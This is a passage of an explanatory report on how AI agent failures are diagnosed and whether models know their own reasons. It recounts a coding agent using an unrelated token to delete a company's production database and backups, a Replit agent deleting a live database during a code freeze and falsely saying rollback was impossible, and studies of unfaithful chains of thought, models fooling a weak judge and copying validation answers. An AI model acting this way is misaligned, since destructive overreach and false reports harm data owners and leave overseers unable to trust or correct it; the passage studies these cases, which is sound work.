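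This comes closest to establishing a cause, because the outcome changes when the step does, but it has the same problem with luck. The search also runs backwards and stops at the first repair that works, so it may miss an earlier step whose repair would also have worked, even though HPFA's definition specifies the earliest such step. Zhu and colleagues tested it mainly on mathematics and coding, where rerunning is easy and harmless. An agent that has already sent an email or deleted a file can't be rerun from the middle unless somebody has saved a copy of its environment.

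### Failures without one faulty step

The definition of a decisive error also depends on what counts as a correction. If Planner had asked for the March 2026 invoices at step 1, Finder would presumably have opened the right file. The formula, read literally, then makes step 1 the decisive error, though many people would call that request incomplete rather than wrong. A detailed enough first instruction could prevent the failure in almost any run. AgenTracer limits this problem by requiring corrections to be small, but someone still has to judge how small they must be.

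Sometimes no step qualifies, because correcting any one of them would still leave the task failed. Suppose Analyst's script also left out the invoices in euros, and did so in every rerun. Neither opening the right file nor fixing the script would be enough on its own to produce the right total, just as no single repair was enough for the robot with the stuck door contact. In such cases HPFA can end without naming a step, and AgenTracer adds no label, so AgenTracer's training data will contain too few failures with several independent causes.

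Annotators can also disagree because they define the critical step differently. Barke and colleagues define it as the earliest failure from which the agent does not recover. In one Who&When trajectory, they found that the orchestrator had recovered from the labelled failure by switching from its browsing agent to its file agent. The failure it did not recover from came later, when it invented a file path. A method that picked this later step would be wrong by the Who&When label and right by Barke and colleagues' label. Three annotators on their team agreed closely about the type of failure, with an average kappa of 0.89 on 30 trajectories (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). But people can agree that an agent misread a tool's output and still disagree about which misreading was decisive.

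The biggest omission is causes outside the agents' own steps. Based on Barke and colleagues' percentages, about 45 of their 170 failures fall into four categories: an incomplete request, a missing tool, a block by a safety policy or access restriction, and a broken connection. In these cases, about a quarter of the total, naming an agent and a step would show when the run failed but lead developers to fix the wrong thing.

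*Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes some of these causes. Its system, FlowFixer, diagnoses failures in workflows that people assemble from ready-made blocks. The 16 root causes it covers include poor prompts, badly ordered blocks and unavailable services. FlowFixer then proposes a repair and runs the repaired workflow, which succeeded for 71 per cent of failures. As with the robot's lower speed limit, a repair that works doesn't show that the diagnosis was right.

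One way to avoid disputes about labels is to cause the failures deliberately. Cloud engineers already do this with chaos engineering, in which they break parts of a running service to see how it copes. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) applies the idea to five agent systems, with faults such as failed tools, slow responses, corrupted outputs, messages sent to the wrong agent and bypassed safety checks. Its 275 runs include controls without a fault, and the diagnosing software has no access to the markers that show where each fault was injected. The location of each fault is therefore known, even when it is in a tool. But the benchmark can test diagnosis only for the ten types of fault its designers chose to inject, and some faults, such as badly granted permissions or a missing backup, don't occur at any particular step.

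## The coding agent that deleted a database and explained why

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles bookings, payments and customer records for car rental firms. The agent was Cursor, a programming assistant, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, asked the agent why it had deleted the database, and it replied with a list of its own failings, which he published as a confession. Press reports disagree on details, so the best evidence comes from Crane and Railway, the company that hosted the data.

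Crane describes the sequence of events, which took nine seconds, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it found that some login credentials didn't match. It looked for an access token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send one command to Railway's API, the interface through which programs control the service. The command deleted the volume, Railway's unit of disk storage, that held the production (live) database, along with the backups.

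Crane fell back on a three-month-old backup, and on Saturday rental firms had customers at the counter whose bookings they could not find. Railway recovered the data on Sunday, half an hour after its chief executive, Jake Cooper, contacted Crane, according to Leib (2026) in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Railway also kept disaster backups at another site. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the command had made the ordinary backups look unavailable.

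### Rival accounts and their repairs

The agent's confession attributed the deletion to guessing and breaking its rules. Crane mainly blamed missing safeguards at Cursor and Railway. Cooper told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" with a token that had full permissions had called an old part of the API that lacked Railway's delay on deletions. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to undo the deletion.

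Another critic, in *AI Can't Be Accountable, So We Must Be* (2026), objects that Crane held Cursor, Claude and Railway accountable but not himself. The objection is fair, because PocketOS had no recent backup outside Railway and had left a powerful token where an agent could find it.

| Whose account | Cause | Repair it implies | Effect on 24 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | it guessed and broke its rules | a model or instructions that make it check and ask | no deletion |
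| Crane | the API asked for no confirmation | a confirmation step that an agent can't complete | no deletion |
| Crane | backups sat in the volume they protected | backups stored elsewhere | deletion, but little lost data |
| Railway | the token gave access to everything | a clearer choice of narrower tokens | perhaps no deletion |
| Railway | the API deleted at once | a 48-hour delay | a deletion that Crane could undo |
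| Crane's critic | the founder's own choices | tokens out of agents' reach, and an independent backup | no deletion, or little lost data |

These accounts can all be true, just as the robot's camera label and planner rule both caused its collision, but they don't all explain the same outcome. If the agent had asked first, the volume would have survived, whereas a delay or a separate backup would only have made the loss easier to reverse. So an investigator has to specify whether the failure was the deletion or the weekend without data.

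Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway's tokens could be limited. Crane wrote that they could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project, and says Crane's token was the broadest kind, which covers a whole account. He concedes that the steps for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious.

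On that evidence Crane was wrong about projects and environments, but Abdelwahab mentions no token limited to a particular operation, such as editing domains. A company's web domains usually belong to its production system, so a token limited to production would have suited Crane's purpose, but the agent could apparently still have used it to delete the production volume.

Railway chose the fix that depends least on how agents behave. It announced in *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026) that the 48-hour delay now covers deletions through the API. According to Railway's documentation, its command-line tool also blocks AI agents from deleting files from a volume, but that rule would not have stopped an agent that called the API directly. Like the robot's lower speed limit, the delay should help whatever the cause, so its success can't confirm that the agent's confession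 was accurate.

Incident databases have also published automated explanations of the deletion. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes it to "misinterpreting a routine task", although neither Crane nor the agent had described any confusion about the task. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469*, an automatic classifier marks "AI" as the main cause. Neither entry would help someone choose between the repairs in the table.

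### The confession, statement by statement

The confession mixes statements that need quite different evidence.

| What the agent wrote, in paraphrase | Type of claim | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The user never asked for a deletion | event | the user's messages in the log |
| It did not check whether environments shared the volume | event | every tool call before the deletion |
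| It did not read Railway's documentation | event | the same tool calls, and any documents already in its context |
| Its rules told it never to guess | rule | the system prompt and PocketOS's project rules |
| Its rules banned destructive git commands unless the user asked for them | rule | the same texts |
| It violated every principle it had | verdict | all the rules, compared with the whole log |
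| Deleting a volume is irreversible | fact about Railway | an attempt at recovery |
| It guessed that the deletion would affect only staging | inner cause | reruns in which it knows that the volume is live |
| It acted to "fix" the credential mismatch | inner cause | reruns without the mismatch |
| It did not understand what it was doing | inner cause | none, until someone specifies what it failed to understand |

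Anyone with the log can check the events. Crane had it and disputed none of them, but outsiders have to rely on him because his post reproduces only the final command and the confession. An event can also be reported accurately and still have made no difference to the outcome. For example, the agent may well have skipped Railway's documentation, but the line Crane quotes from it warns only that wiping a volume deletes its backups, so reading that line would not have told the agent that this volume was live.

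One of the rules the agent quoted covers commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code. Deleting a storage volume isn't a git command, so the agent didn't break the rule as worded. Crane later describes it as a rule against running "destructive operations", which is broader than the wording in the confession. The difference affects the fix, because enforcing the rule would prevent a deletion like this only if the rule covered it. Otherwise the rule needs rewriting. An agent can also quote a rule accurately from its instructions even if the rule had no influence on what it did.

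"I guessed" is harder to test because it combines three claims: that the agent treated the volume as belonging to staging, that it had no good evidence for this, and that it would have acted differently had it known better. Reasoning logged before the command, such as "this only affects staging", would support the first claim. Showing that the assumption mattered would require a counterfactual test, which means restarting the agent just before the deletion, telling it that the live system uses this volume, and resampling. If it deleted the volume just as often, the guess was not the cause. The test should use a dummy version of Railway's API so that no real data is at risk.

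*If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports a comparable experiment on a model that often copied the answers to its validation data into its code. The model stopped when the surrounding software made it write down after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this. The post interprets the result as a sign of poor judgement rather than deliberate cheating. PocketOS's agent could similarly be required to write down which environment a volume belongs to before deleting it.

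The confession may even be wrong about what the agent deleted. The agent wrote of "a staging volume", but Abdelwahab calls it a production volume. Either the two environments shared one volume, or the agent picked the wrong one and repeated the mistake in its confession. Railway's records could show which happened, and therefore whether PocketOS needed to separate its environments.

The agent, Crane and Abdelwahab all seem to agree that the agent was trying to fix something, but this is weaker corroboration than it looks because their accounts may not be independent. Crane put "fix" in quotation marks, just as the agent had, and Abdelwahab, writing after Crane's post, described the deletion as a step towards fixing something unrelated. Crane may have found the motive in the log, but all three versions could equally come from the agent's confession.

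Abdelwahab adds another internal cause, that agents often don't correctly understand the difference between staging and production. He may be right, but he offers no test of this either. *What a tiny arithmetic transformer taught me* points out how easy it is to fit such explanations after the event. If an agent crosses a boundary, we can say that finishing the task mattered more to it, and if it stops, we can say that it understood and respected the boundary.

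### Replit's agent and the rollback

Nine months earlier, in July 2025, another coding agent had explained a deletion, and some of what it told its user was false. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, had spent nine days building an app with an agent from Replit. The agent then deleted the live database during a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change. The database held records on 1,206 executives and almost as many companies. According to SaaStr, Lemkin had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters.

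Fortune (2025) reported that the agent, when questioned, admitted running commands without permission and said it had panicked when its database queries came back empty. An investigator could use a log to confirm the commands and the empty results, but not the panic. The agent also wrote that it had destroyed "months of work". The app was little more than a week old, though some of the data may have taken months to collect.

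The agent's statements about recovery were wrong. Lemkin wrote, in posts that LatestLY reproduces, that the agent had told him a rollback (a return to an earlier saved version) was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. He then found that the rollback worked. He could have learned this without trying it, because Replit's documentation, which The Stack quotes, listed database changes among the things a rollback restores. Lemkin told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent.

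SaaStr's account calls the false claim deception, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. If so, the agent may simply have made up a plausible answer. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 paper on investigating models' motives, warns that a worrying action can come from confusion, so the action alone doesn't prove bad intent.

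Replit could test Masad's explanation by putting the documentation into the agent's context at the same point and asking again whether a rollback would work. If the agent then answered correctly almost every time, missing information would explain the error. It would not explain Lemkin's other complaint, that the agent had been covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports before the deletion.

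SaaStr's list of what went wrong repeats the agent's word "panicked", though in quotation marks, so here too the human account includes part of a self-report. The agent had been working on the live database, and Replit's documentation now describes a separate development database for agent sessions. This was Replit's main repair, and it did not rely on the self-report. NDTV reported that Masad also promised a postmortem to determine exactly what had happened.

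Both agents told their users that a loss was permanent when it wasn't. Claude's mistake was more understandable, because the part of Railway's API that it called offered no undo, and Crane could not see a recent backup either. For the owner of the data, the most urgent part of an agent's account to check is any claim about recovery, and the owner can check it without knowing why the agent acted.

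### A borrowed transcript

How people ask for these explanations also affects what they get. Goedecke recounts in *Do not yell at the language model* that Lemkin asked the agent for a grovelling letter of apology to Replit's support staff. Crane only asked why, but the agent's reply opened with an obscene rule in capitals against guessing. *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession*, published by Gizmodo, links the abject tone to the obsequiousness of consumer chatbots. A model that tends to agree with its user will probably accept blame from an angry user, whatever caused the failure.

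A thought experiment from discussions of model forensics, the study of why a model did something worrying, shows that a model can explain an action fluently without knowing its cause. An investigator gives one model the log of another model's run, says that the log is its own, and asks why it acted as it did. If a different company's model had deleted PocketOS's volume, and Crane had shown Claude the log as its own and asked for its reasons, Claude could easily have replied that it had guessed, skipped the documentation and broken its rules. Because Claude had not made the decision, it would have had no access to the cause and would have taken its whole answer from the log and from general knowledge of how such accidents happen.

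The agent could have produced its real confession in the same way. The confession may still be true, but its fluency is not evidence that the agent knew why it acted.

The thought experiment leaves open the possibility that a model sometimes has better information about its own run than another model would. When a language model answers a question about an earlier step, it can draw on the activations it computed for the text up to that step, some of which produced the action. A different model reading the same log computes its own activations for those words, but they played no part in the original choice. An agent explaining itself therefore has a possible source of privileged access. Experiments are needed to determine whether models use it and how accurate their self-reports are. Some agent software also replaces the early part of a long session with a summary, so the agent then has to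 explain steps it can no longer read.

Crane could easily run this thought experiment for real. He could cut his log off just after the deletion, give it to several other models as their own work, and ask each why it had deleted the volume. If most also wrote that they had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, the agent's explanation would be no more than the obvious reading of the log.

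## Experiments on whether language models know why they acted

Crane could compare his agent's reasons with the guesses of other models, and psychologists have long made the same comparison with people. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, had 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib, but the omission made no detectable difference to how moved the students said they were. Yet 86 per cent of those who had read the description said it had increased the emotional impact, and students who had not read it predicted almost the same effect. The readers were therefore wrong about what had affected them, and no more accurate than students who were only guessing.

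### People who misreport their reasons

In another study, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied that it had mattered when the interviewers asked about it, an example of confabulation.

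Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain a choice by applying general ideas about what causes such choices, rather than by recalling how they made it. Their explanations are therefore right when the real cause is the obvious one.

Some of the evidence is weaker than the article's reputation suggests. In one study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, memorising the pairs raised the share of students who gave the expected word (here, "Tide") from 10 to 20 per cent on average. The students almost never mentioned the word pairs when explaining their answers, and gave reasons such as "My mother uses Tide". But about half of those who gave the expected word would have given it without the cue, so some of their explanations may have been correct. When the experimenters asked directly about the pairs, about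 a third of the students said they had probably been affected.

Nisbett and Wilson also admitted that people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that their studies don't show that people can never be accurate. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) found that no experimental programme was continuing Nisbett and Wilson's work, although their article was perhaps the most cited in its field. A philosophical reply, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), argues that sceptics have misread the stocking study because they misunderstand what introspection is supposed to reveal.

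### Hints planted in the question

Researchers can run such experiments on a language model far more cleanly, because they can give it the same question with and without the suspected influence. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues added misleading features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an expert. The features changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention them. Later studies turned this into a standard test:

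1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, with a hint that points to a wrong option.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer changed to the hinted option.
4. Count how often the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

In 2025 Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. In a related experiment, models trained by reinforcement learning to exploit the hints for reward mentioned this in their reasoning less than 2 per cent of the time. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts these results and extends the test to 12 models with openly available weights.

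Young used 498 exam questions and six kinds of hint, which produced 10,276 changed answers for the main analysis. The models acknowledged the hint in 70 per cent of them, with individual models ranging from 40 to 90 per cent. The rate also varied widely with the type of hint: 79 per cent for a stolen answer key, 54 per cent for a Stanford professor's opinion, and 36 per cent for a claim that the model had chosen the same option in an earlier conversation.

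These percentages depend on the experiment as well as the model. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39 per cent in Anthropic's study and 75 per cent in Young's. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reported 59 per cent for R1 and 7 per cent for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Young's hints were more explicit than Anthropic's, which probably made them easier to acknowledge.

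The admission rate also depends on the scoring method. Young's main judge was another language model, which assessed whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A looser procedure that began with a keyword search raised the admission rate for the professor's opinion from 54 to 97 per cent. A keyword search would count any mention of the professor as an admission, even if the model then presented its answer as the result of its own analysis.

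Some of the models may also have been right not to credit the hint, because an answer can switch to the hinted option by chance. One of Young's hints, which the main analysis left out, only moved the hinted option to the top of the list, and 186 answers switched to that option. If chance produced as many switches under every hint, it would account for 29 per cent of the switches under the "earlier conversation" hint. Removing these would raise that hint's score from 36 to about 50 per cent, still the lowest.

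The admissions appeared mostly in the chains of thought. A rough keyword count found the hint in about 88 per cent of the chains of thought but only 29 per cent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. A company that logs only final answers would lose most of this evidence.

Models also give unfaithful reasons when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models' answers to ordinary prompts can show a consistent bias that their reasoning never mentions.

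### A sum explained the schoolbook way

Hint experiments detect explanations that leave out a cause, but an explanation can also describe steps that never happened. In 2025 Anthropic's interpretability researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of pathways estimated the total, another computed the last digit as 5 because 6 and 9 make 15, and together they gave 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. That method is correct, and most people would describe it the same way, but the researchers found no sign of it when they traced the model's computation. Their tracing is approximate, because it relies on a simplified stand-in for the real network. Training text contains many explanations of carrying but no descriptions of this network's pathways, so the model had apparently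 learned to do sums and to explain them separately. Nisbett and Wilson's readers likewise explained their reactions with a general theory.

### Reporting weights that training put there

The best evidence in models' favour comes from experiments in which researchers set the causes themselves. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini (that is, trained them further) to make choices on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, was always buying a flat. Each kind of choice had five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each attribute had a random weight between −100 and +100. The character preferred whichever option had the higher score:

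score = w₁o₁ + w₂o₂ + w₃o₃ + w₄o₄ + w₅o₅

Here w is an attribute's weight and o is the option's value for that attribute, on a common scale. A Macbeth with a large negative weight on ceiling height would avoid high ceilings. The training examples contained 50 choices per character but never the weights.

The researchers then had each model make 5,000 new choices and worked out the weights it had actually learned by fitting them to those choices. In separate conversations, where the model could not see its earlier choices, they asked how heavily it was weighting each attribute. Because the weights were random, the model could not infer them from common sense.

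The correlation between reported and actual weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. Before fine-tuning, the correlations on the same questions were 0.10 and about zero. So the fine-tuned models' reports partly reflected their actual weights, though GPT-4o's reports accounted for only about 29 per cent of the variation in its weights.

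Training improved the reports. The researchers showed the models the correct weights for half the characters and tested them on the other half, and the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Plunkett and colleagues' best result for people was close to this, about 0.80, in a 2025 study much more favourable to introspection than Nisbett and Wilson's.

In this setting, an accurate report of the weights can also explain a single choice. Macbeth prefers flat a to flat b when the sum of w(a − b) over the five attributes is positive. Ceiling height is therefore a but-for cause of that choice if removing its term makes the sum negative. When an agent deletes a database, investigators have no such short list of attributes to check.

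The training also improved reports about preferences that the researchers had not instilled, such as which cereal a model thought Jean Valjean would like. Those correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This result is harder to interpret because many models probably share ideas about what Jean Valjean would eat. Plunkett and colleagues did not test whether another model could have reported the same weights.

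The experiments also did not show how the models produced their reports. A model might somehow have looked up its weights, or the fine-tuning that taught it to choose like Macbeth might also have taught it to describe Macbeth's tastes.

### Predicting experiments on the model's own network

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) made the missing comparison with other models in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They ran experiments on a target model, then trained several "explainer" models to predict the results. One explainer started as a copy of the target. If models have privileged access to their own computations, that copy should learn to explain the target better than the other explainers can.

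The explainer had three tasks. The first was to describe the kind of text, such as the names of cities, that triggers a given feature, which is a pattern in the target's activations. The second was to predict how the target's answer would change when the researchers patched in activations from a different sentence. The third was a version of the hint test: predicting whether removing a hint would change the target's answer, and to what.

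| Task | Target | Trained copy of the target | Another trained model | Target without training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe a feature (score out of 100) | Llama-3.1-8B | 76 | 70 (Qwen3-8B) | 40 |
| Predict the result of patching (exactly right) | Qwen3-8B | 64% | 54% (Llama-3.1-8B) | 5% |
| Predict the effect of removing a hint (exactly right) | Qwen3-8B | 83% | 58% (Llama-3.1-8B) | 9% |

The copy's advantage over the other model was therefore 6 points for features, 10 for patching and 25 for hints. Llama beat Qwen when Llama was the target, so the advantage can't be explained just by Qwen being the better learner. But training made a far bigger difference than whether the model was a copy of the target. The untrained Qwen could hardly predict the effect of patching, so an ordinary model's unprompted account of its own workings deserves little trust.

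Llama-3-8B and a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to follow instructions described the target's features as well as the target's own copy did, scoring 77. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 64, but this rose to 74 when the researchers first trained a layer to translate the target's activations into the larger model's. The advantage therefore seems to come from having similar activations rather than from being the same model. If so, a close relative of a failed model might explain it nearly as well as the model itself.

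The hint result shows the largest gap but provides the least evidence about inner workings. A copy of Qwen can work out what Qwen would answer without the hint by answering the question itself. This gives it a real advantage over Llama, but it only repeats the calculation and requires no record of how Qwen reached its earlier answer.

### Predictions about oneself and about AI in general

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested how well models can predict their own ordinary behaviour, which neither of the previous studies did. It used nine evaluations of behaviour such as lying under pressure, misusing tools and giving in to users who are wrong. It covered six small or medium-sized models and three leading ones, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5.

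Each evaluation measures how often a model shows a particular behaviour under a range of conditions. For example, the evaluation on giving in measures how often a model abandons a correct answer after the user objects, across different academic subjects. Blandfort and Pawar asked each model to predict its own rates and correlated the predictions with the measured rates. They then asked the models the same questions about "capable AI agents in general".

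| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| Description of the situation, asked about itself | 0.04 |
| Description of the situation, asked about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The exact test questions, asked about itself | 0.24 |
| The exact test questions, asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions, average of other models' answers about themselves | 0.35 |
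| Average measured behaviour of the other models | 0.53 |

Asking about the model itself gained nothing. The comparison with other models' answers exaggerates the failure a little, because an average of many answers contains less random error than a single answer. A fairer test is whether each model's answers fit its own behaviour better than that of other models. They correlated at 0.27 with its own behaviour and at 0.25 with that of other models, an advantage of only 0.02.

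The self-predictions did poorly even on evaluations of whether agents follow company policy, where almost all the reliably measurable variation was specific to the model. Their failure might matter less on academic ability, where models behaved nearly alike and there was little individual behavior to predict.

The one consistent effect of first-person questions was to make the answers more flattering. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given a description of the situation predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. With the exact test questions, the difference was 9 points. Blandfort and Pawar therefore advise against taking reassurance from a model's statement that it would not do something.

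They also fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. The models got better at predicting the behaviour they had trained on, but the training changed that behaviour, so the predictions partly described how they had behaved before it. The improvement didn't carry over to other evaluations.

These results conflict less with Plunkett and colleagues' than they seem to. Random weights for Macbeth's flat have nothing to do with how AI systems usually behave, so the models could report them only by drawing on the effects of their own training. Models seem to rely on general knowledge about AI instead when it gives a plausible answer, as it usually does for questions about why an agent broke a rule. However, Blandfort and Pawar tested predictions, whereas an agent explaining a past action can at least consult the record of that action.

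### Questions and wording that change the report

Asking a model to report its state can change that state. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, trained probes to measure four states, such as interest and impulsivity, from the activations of eight models with up to 27 billion parameters. At each turn of a conversation, they also asked the model to rate the same state from 0 to 9. The question typically moved the probe's reading by about three standard deviations, and a question about the length of the last reply moved it just as far. The ratings tracked the reading after the question much better than the reading before it, but someone questioning an agent after an incident wants to know its state before the question.

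The description of an agent's tools can have a similar effect. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, gave four leading models of late 2025 a data-entry task that was impossible to complete, and had them rate their distress from 1 to 7 with every action. One tool was described as restoring the system's "equilibrium" but did nothing for the task. After using it, the models rated their distress 1.17 points lower on average, although none of the study's 200 runs succeeded. A tool with a neutral description had a smaller effect.

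Szeider points out that the tool's description might have changed an inner state, which the ratings then reflected accurately. Even so, the ratings did not reflect how the task was going. The same doubt applies to the Replit agent's statement that it had panicked, because the word may reflect how people describe such situations more than anything that caused the deletion.

### Training a model to confess

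Developers can also train models to report their own misconduct. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After answering a user, the model receives a system message requesting a confession, in which it must list the instructions it should have followed, assess whether it followed each one, and note anything uncertain.

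A separate judge scores the confession only for honesty. That score does not affect the reward for the original answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting that it cheated. In tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4 per cent of cases on average.

As OpenAI words it, that figure is a share of all cases, not just of the violations. If the model had broken an instruction in a fifth of the cases, it would have concealed or missed about 22 per cent of its violations. OpenAI attributes almost all the failures to confusion, for example when the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not noticed a mistake.

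In one hard test of the training, OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge, which the model learned to fool with its main answers. Its confessions still became more accurate, apparently because admitting a trick was easier than inventing a convincing denial. A critic on the forum LessWrong, in *being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, doubts that this will last. As models get better at predicting which false statements will go undetected, a confession that nothing went wrong could become as hard to check as the original work.

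One of OpenAI's examples shows the difference between admitting a failure and explaining it. A user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled an 11-word sentence "(12)" and a 19-word sentence "(18)". In its confession, the model correctly reported that it had not met the requirement, which can be checked by counting, and added that it had tried but failed. Its chain of thought was more informative about the cause, since the model had noted there that exact counts were hard to ensure and that it should approximate.

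OpenAI makes the same distinction. Confessions address whether the model broke its instructions, while a chain of thought can show how it came to do so. The PocketOS agent's confession combined a list of broken rules with an explanation of why it broke them, and confession training would mainly help with the list. To reward correct reasons as well, a developer would have to know the real causes, for instance by rerunning the model with an edited prompt.

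### Evidence from inside the explanation

Suppose a hint changes a model's answer, but the model's explanation never mentions the hint. Eftekharizadeh (2026) points out in *What Would Falsify It?* that two processes could have produced that explanation. The model might have made up a story from the question and the answer, without using anything else the hint had caused. Or it might have drawn on the state that the hint produced, without naming the hint. The transcript would be the same in both cases. An explanation that does mention the hint is also ambiguous, because the model can reread the hint in the prompt.

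Large numbers of transcripts can provide some evidence about where a model's explanations come from. If a model regularly explains itself better than an equally well-informed outsider, as in Li and colleagues' experiments, it must be using something the outsider lacks. But the model could be running the same calculation again, so the comparison can't establish that the explanation used the original state. To establish that, researchers have to intervene in the activations.

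Eftekharizadeh tested this with small models. Telling three models that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option made them 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to choose it. When asked afterwards why they had chosen it, they credited the expert in 0.4 to 6.4 per cent of cases. The paper then examines three kinds of evidence that researchers often treat as proof that one computation uses information from another. Each kind has a less interesting explanation and needs a control that can rule it out.

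| Apparent evidence | Less interesting explanation | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few parts of the network account for most of the hint's effect on the explanation | Those parts matter for any fluent text | The same number of similar parts, picked at random | The chosen parts had 1.85 times the effect, short of the required 2 |
| Copying activations from the answering run into the explaining run shifts the explanation | Any foreign activations would shift it | Activations from a run with a different hint | Nearly the same shift, 0.189 compared with 0.194 |
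| Editing a pattern that encodes the hinted option shifts the explanation | The method of finding patterns yields ones that shift text anyway | A pattern found the same way after scrambling the hint labels | In the strongest case, the scrambled pattern had 61 to 76% of the effect |

The "shift" here is a change in the model's next-word probabilities just before the explanation starts, so the text the model writes may stay the same.

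The scrambled pattern is the most instructive control. In the model with the strongest effect, editing this pattern, which contained no correct information about the hint, had most of the effect of editing the real one. Without this control, most researchers would have considered the experiment a success, because the real pattern predicted the hinted option almost perfectly and editing it had more effect than editing a random pattern of similar shape.

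Eftekharizadeh therefore counts only the excess over the control:

specific effect = effect of the real edit − effect of the control edit

A result passes only if the real edit has a clear effect, the control reproduces less than half of that effect, with allowance for statistical error, and the control's own effect is close to zero. All three main models failed. Their explanations might still have depended on the hint through some part of the network that the edits missed.

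A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed on one measure, but the result has two weaknesses. The real edits and the control edits changed the activations by different amounts, which could explain the difference in their effects. The design also kept the model's answer fixed while changing which option the expert had named, so the expert agreed with the answer in one version and disagreed in the other. The explanation might have responded to that disagreement rather than to the cause of the answer.

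A better test might hint at the same option in both runs but change the source of the hint, for example from an expert to a leaked answer key. The hint would then agree with the answer both times, and only the reason for choosing it would differ. If swapping the matching internal state changed the explanation, and a scrambled edit of equal size did not, that would be good evidence that the explanation drew on what had produced the answer.

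## Testing explanations by rerunning the model

Eftekharizadeh wanted to find out where inside a network an explanation comes from. Investigators who have to act on an explanation can start with an easier test, checking whether it predicts what the model will do when the input changes. Researchers call this property counterfactual simulatability. One such test would be to return the robot to the glass door after dark.

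The test is fairly easy to pass. An explanation can do so by naming the right word in a prompt, without describing the network's computation or the training that made the model sensitive to that word.

Researchers had run such tests mainly in narrow settings such as planted hints, because they knew the causes of few other failures. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated the search for more failures with known causes. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), has one language model look for odd behaviour in another and edit the prompt until the first model can explain that behaviour.

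### How CHIVE works

1. Sample. The target model answers thousands of prompts, 30 times each. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots.
2. Screen. An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads each set of answers and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30 per cent of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question that detects the behaviour in a single answer.
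3. Investigate. The investigator runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each one it edits the prompt, collects a new set of answers and measures how often the behaviour now occurs. A separate model applies the yes-or-no question to every answer.
4. Verify. A judge model scores from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation. Only investigations that score at least 8 go into the evaluation data.

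The wording of the yes-or-no question stays fixed, so the investigator can't redefine the behaviour after seeing the results.

An investigation for the evaluation data costs about $1.90 in fees for the Claude models. A shorter one for training data, with 10 answers per experiment instead of 30, costs about 90 cents. Neither figure includes the cost of running the target model.

### The misread function

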